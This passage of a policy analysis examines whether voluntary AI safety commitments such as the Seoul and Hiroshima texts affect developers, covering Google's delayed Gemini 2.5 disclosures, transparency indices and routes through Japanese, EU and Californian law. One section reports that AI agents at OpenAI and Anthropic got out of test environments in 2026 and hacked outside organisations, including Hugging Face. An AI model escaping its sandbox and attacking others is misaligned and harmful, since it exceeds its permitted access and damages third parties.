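Google replied that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations. Fortune had also asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, as the British one had with earlier versions of Gemini, but Google did not say in its statement. About a week later, three weeks after the release, the company published a six-page model card, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome".

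The dispute resumed on 29 August, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online. They accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments (PauseAI UK, 2025). They also called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's August report (2025), and asked Google to clarify its commitment.

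Google told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. But it also said that it gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 only after the March release, so members of the public could use the model before the institute tested it.

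Whether Google broke its commitments depends on the commitment. Google says it assessed the risks before release, as paragraph I requires, and nobody has shown otherwise. The parliamentarians' case is stronger on paragraphs VII and VIII, which required Google to be open about its safety work and explain any role for outsiders. The text sets no deadline, so Google can argue that a model card in April and an answer in August were enough. That reading would make the commitment nearly useless, because people need the information when they start using a model. Calling the release a preview is also a weak defense, since the text makes no exception for previews.

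The case that companies broke their commitments is weakest on testing by the British government. Signatories of the Seoul text agreed to consider results from their "home governments" as appropriate, meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. Google DeepMind is in London, but Google's headquarters are in California, so the text did not require Google to give the British institute access before release.

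At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Google probably released the model before its safety documents were ready because waiting would have meant losing its lead over competitors. Public pressure may have prompted it to publish the model card about a week after Fortune's article, but Google might have been about to publish it anyway. The commitments did not prevent the delay in publishing the safety documents, but they gave journalists and parliamentarians a specific promise to hold the company to, and Google felt it had to answer them.

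### Whether disclosure is rising or falling

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known repeated measure of openness, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

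Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues added indicators, for instance on how companies acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. As with the Hiroshima reports, the averages for the two years are therefore not directly comparable.

Participation also affects the scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's and Mistral's. A company that fills in its own report can disclose new information, whereas the researchers can use only what they find.

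Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also states that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. This is probably the Foundation Model Transparency Index's result rather than a separate measurement, since that index shows the same rise and fall.

The Future of Life Institute's grades show a similar trend, though they cover safety in general and not just disclosure. Of the eight companies it graded in both late 2025 and mid-2026, four received a lower overall grade the second time, Meta received a higher one, and three received the same grade. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work between the two rounds, which may explain some of the lower grades.

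Partnership on AI examined what happens after a model's release. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They checked, among other things, whether developers share information on how people use their models, support research into the models' effects on society, and report incidents. The organisation's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) calls progress "uneven" and warns that developers increasingly share information privately, and that both voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage this.

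Together, these measures suggest that public disclosure fell in 2025, though probably by less than 18 points, and that it has not clearly recovered. Total disclosure may have fallen less, or even risen, if regulators now receive information that companies used to publish or never shared, but outsiders cannot check this.

Disclosure fell after most of the leading developers had signed several voluntary commitments, which does not fit the idea that such commitments steadily make companies more open. Commercial incentives fit the evidence better. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reports from interviews that developers often give low priority to disclosing where their data comes from, what their models cost or who moderates their content, unless disclosure helps to sell a product or satisfies a regulator. Wan and colleagues suggest that public pressure also has a limited effect. The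 large developers in the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the middle of their index, perhaps because a very low score would embarrass them but a very high one would gain them little.

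## How declarations reach developers through law, purchasing and standards

If developers respond mainly to regulators and customers, a declaration might still affect them indirectly, by changing what those regulators and customers ask for. This indirect argument has three premises:

1. Endorsing a declaration shapes what governments or customers require.
2. Those requirements bind developers.
3. Outsiders can trace the content of the requirements to the declaration.

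If a government joined the Friends Group, copied the Code's action on sharing incident information into a statute, and fined developers that hid serious failures, all three premises would hold. The Code would then have influenced even developers that had never heard of it. The first premise would fail if the government had drafted the same rule before joining, and the second would fail if it put the rule in voluntary guidance instead of a statute.

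The third premise is the easiest to check because officials often name their sources. But they may cite a declaration to show international support for a policy they had already chosen, so a citation does not prove the first premise.

### Japan's AI law and guidelines

Japan's AI law took full effect in September 2025, and officials have linked it to the Hiroshima process. The law requires the government to prepare guidelines that follow international norms. In its plan for those guidelines, Japan's Cabinet Office named the Hiroshima documents and the OECD AI Principles as the norms to consult.

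The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) asks businesses, including foreign ones, to use international norms, and a note gives the Hiroshima Code and Guiding Principles as examples. Another note suggests that organisations manage their risks using the Reporting Framework and standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI.

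The communications ministry (MIC) and the economy ministry (METI) also publish guidelines for businesses. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026) shows that the annex for developers has a section on the Code. The main text has a section on the Guiding Principles. Tracked changes in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026) show that officials replaced that section's generic heading, about businesses involved with advanced AI, with the name of the Hiroshima text.

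The third premise therefore holds in Japan, but the second mostly does not. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the law places only limited obligations on private companies, which must cooperate with the government. Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the law as having no specific obligations or penalties. Both sets of guidelines are voluntary, so a developer would not break the law by ignoring the Code.

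Japan is also a poor test of the first premise, because it led the drafting of the Hiroshima texts. Its officials may have written existing Japanese policy into them and then cited them at home. The Strategic Headquarters took its main elements, such as safety, fairness and transparency, from principles Japan had adopted in March 2019, four years before the Hiroshima summit. It also added advice not among the Code's 11 actions, for instance on keeping services running after a system failure. A country that joined the Friends Group later and then changed a draft law to match the Code would provide much better evidence of influence.

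### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose AI models have legal duties under the EU's AI Act, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out detailed measures for meeting them. Developers can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The link to Hiroshima is less explicit in the EU than in Japan. Under the AI Act, codes of practice should take "international approaches" into account. That phrase could cover the Hiroshima Code, the Seoul commitments, technical standards and much else. To show that a particular measure came from Hiroshima, a researcher would need a draft, an official explanation or a drafter's account that identifies Hiroshima as the source.

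The drafters of the EU Code could also draw on existing industry practice. One commitment in the Code requires developers to divide responsibility for risk among four functions: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that this commitment reflects best practice in other safety-critical industries. Leading AI companies also had their own voluntary safety practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares these in detail with the safety measures in the Code's third draft.

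### CeSIA's comparison

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework with the AI Act and the EU Code. According to an article published by the OECD, CeSIA found that the EU rules cover the topics of 80% of the framework's questions, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules.

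The second percentage applies only to the first group, so about 46% of all questions align strongly or partly with the EU rules (0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464). About 34% are on subjects the rules cover but match them less closely, and 20% fall outside the rules. The article does not separate strong matches from partial ones, so the share of strong matches could be well below 46%.

These figures help companies that want to reuse their EU paperwork, but they are much less useful for tracing influence, because the same overlap could have arisen in several ways.

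| Possible explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The EU borrowed from Hiroshima | The AI Act repeats an unusual example from the Hiroshima Code, but CeSIA compared the 2026 questionnaire |
| The OECD borrowed from the EU | Version 2.0 came out ten months after the EU Code |
| Both borrowed from the same sources | Companies' own policies and the Seoul commitments were available to both |
| Each reached similar answers separately | Anyone worried about dangerous models would probably ask about testing, security and incidents |

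The EU finished its Code in July 2025, so version 2.0, which dates from May 2026, cannot have influenced it. The Hiroshima Code itself or the questions in version 1 could still have done so.

Distinctive shared wording is better evidence of borrowing than a shared subject such as "security" or "risk assessment", which proves very little. The Hiroshima Code lists among its risks a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, and recital 110 of the EU AI Act uses almost the same words in its list of risks identified by "international approaches". The G7 published its Code first, so EU legislators probably took the example from it or from a source that both groups used. This gives the third premise some support in the EU. But the recital does not name the Hiroshima process, and recitals explain a law without creating duties of their own. It also does not show where any particular measure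 in the EU Code came from.

### The Commission's powers

The EU's rules and the Reporting Framework differ most in what happens when a developer's account is wrong or incomplete. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| | OECD Reporting Framework | European Commission under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Organisations that volunteer | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
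| Getting information | The OECD can ask for more detail or an extra report | The Commission can request information and access to a model |
| Checking claims | Staff check that answers are complete and links work | The Commission can evaluate the model itself |
| Penalty | Removal from a public list | A recall of the model, or a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales |

The Commission may soon use these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic, which have also filed Hiroshima reports. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies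 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 6 December the Commission had not yet announced an investigation. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the companies' replies. It wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

Even with these powers, the outcome is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover similar incidents in future.

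These cases are good evidence that a regulator can demand answers that the OECD cannot. They do not support the indirect argument for the Hiroshima process, because the Commission's powers come from the AI Act, which it first proposed in 2021.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 also binds developers. It requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic has published a second framework because of this law.

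The Seoul commitments and companies' own policies are closer precedents for SB 53 than the Hiroshima Code. Action 5 of the Code calls for developers to disclose their risk management policies but does not mention thresholds. California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but too inconsistently to protect the public.

The first premise is also harder to defend for California than for a national government. The United States belongs to the Friends Group, but its membership does not bind state legislators, who passed their own law while the Trump administration was arguing for lighter regulation. Advisers or campaigners could still have brought the Code to them. A statement by the bill's sponsor or a committee report crediting the Code would be evidence of this, unlike a shared interest in transparency.

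### The ASEAN guide and technical standards

Singapore and Japan are leading a comparison of the Hiroshima Code with ASEAN's expanded AI guide, which covers generative AI. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group placed the work under ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which Singapore chairs, giving it a direct route to the officials responsible for the guide.

A comparison like this could show a company that follows one text what the other would add. It could also show ASEAN officials where their advice is less detailed, perhaps on protecting model weights. If they then revised the guide to fill the gap, that documented change would fairly strongly support the first premise. But the ASEAN guide is voluntary too, so neither text would bind developers, even if the two matched perfectly. A member government would still have to write the advice into a law or a contract.

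Russo, O'Connor, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From dialogue to delivery*, report from OECD workshops that officials in the region are already looking beyond principles and want help setting priorities and putting policies into practice. Singapore, for instance, relies on existing laws, voluntary guidance and testing tools. A government that takes this approach could use the Code as a checklist without passing a new AI law, which would make the Code's influence hard for outsiders to see.

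Declarations can also reach developers through technical standards. If a standards body wrote the Code's actions into a standard, independent auditors could certify companies against it, and customers could ask for the certificate. This would add the outside check that the Reporting Framework lacks. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* proposes, as future work, bringing the Hiroshima principles into national standards, developing a shared vocabulary, and creating ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress. Japan's guideline likewise recommends the Reporting Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as separate tools, and a company can adopt either without the other.

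### Government purchasing

A government can also set conditions when it buys AI. Japan's Digital Agency has written rules for this. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a database of national policies, lists the results of the Hiroshima process among the sources for the first version, from May 2025. A revised version took effect on 1 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI*.

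Officials must follow the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), which affects suppliers only indirectly. Under it, officials are to secure suppliers' cooperation through tenders, contracts and supervision. They have one check sheet for writing specifications and another for contracts. The rules do not apply to systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information.

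The Digital Agency cites the Hiroshima texts as background, but it tells officials to follow section C of the business guidelines, which covers general principles such as safety and fairness. The Hiroshima Principles are in section D. Although the two sections cover some of the same subjects, this instruction does not make the Hiroshima text a condition of purchase.

When officials buy a cloud service to handle confidential information, they must in principle choose one from a government register of services that have passed a security assessment. Suppliers have an incentive to get their services registered because they can lose sales otherwise. A Hiroshima report would create a similar incentive only if a check sheet or a tender gave suppliers credit for it.

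Even then, the credit would reward filing a report rather than having good practices, because the OECD does not verify the answers. A ministry could do more by writing a developer's answers into the contract, so that a false answer could cost the developer money. For example, if a developer had reported that outside experts test every model before release, the contract could require it to continue that testing and hand over the results.

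### Investors and competitive advantage

Investors could in principle also reward good reports. About 61% of all venture capital went to AI in 2025, so even a modest preference for well-governed companies would involve a lot of money. But Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026) write in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* that investors often discuss whether AI is trustworthy but rarely assess it, and that they have no common disclosure framework or comparable indicators for doing so.

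The OECD published that article in October 2026, 20 months after it opened the Reporting Framework. If investors had been using Hiroshima reports widely, the article would probably have mentioned such an obvious exception. A few funds may read the reports, and an expert group is working on better ways for investors to judge companies.

The claim that reporting brings a competitive advantage comes mainly from those with a stake in the framework. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, made the case in an article published by the OECD. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, was among the first to report and helped develop version 2.0. Japan's Strategic Headquarters also expects companies to gain an advantage by being open about how they manage AI, and Japan is the framework's main sponsor.

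Companies that believe openness wins customers may be right. A bank choosing between two similar AI suppliers could well prefer the one that explains its safeguards. The companies' belief is evidence of why they report, but it doesn't show that customers reward reporting. To test that, a researcher could ask corporate buyers whether they had read a supplier's report before signing a contract, or compare how often reporting and non-reporting suppliers win similar tenders.

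### Whether soft law delays binding rules

Critics worry that voluntary schemes delay or weaken binding requirements rather than lead to them. A government under pressure to legislate can point to a code it has already endorsed, and companies can argue that a new law would duplicate what they already do. When legislators finally act, they may copy the voluntary text's weak wording.

Some of the evidence fits this view. Britain plans to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. Japan based its guidelines partly on the Hiroshima texts, and its AI law has no penalties. Companies also have an interest in the outcome. Goldman calls fragmented regulation the main obstacle to responsible AI adoption and presents a common framework as part of the solution, though she also wants governments to play an active role.

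Japan preferred voluntary rules before the Hiroshima process began, as its 2019 principles show, so it may have promoted a voluntary code abroad because it already favoured one at home. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* rejects the description of Japan's policy as "hands-off", arguing that the policy combines soft and hard law.

The EU is the best example of why voluntary codes need not prevent binding law. Its institutions agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, less than two months after the G7 published the Hiroshima Code, and the Commission can now impose fines under the Act. California passed SB 53 after developers had made voluntary promises at the White House and in Seoul. Its legislators cited companies' existing frameworks as a reason to make such frameworks compulsory, so voluntary practice probably made the law easier to write.

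Neither example settles whether voluntary codes prevent or weaken binding laws. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the Hiroshima summit, so the EU example shows that a voluntary code need not stop a law that is already well advanced. It is weak evidence about countries where ministers are still deciding whether to draft a law. SB 53 might have been stricter if companies had not already settled on a form of self-regulation that legislators could adopt.

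Soft law therefore does not generally prevent binding law, but it may well delay it in some countries. Researchers could test this by checking whether ministers in governments that were considering an AI bill when they endorsed a declaration cited the declaration as a reason to wait. Britain will be a useful case. If negotiations on the Manchester Compact run through 2027 and ministers keep citing them when members of parliament ask for a bill, the critics will have a much stronger argument.
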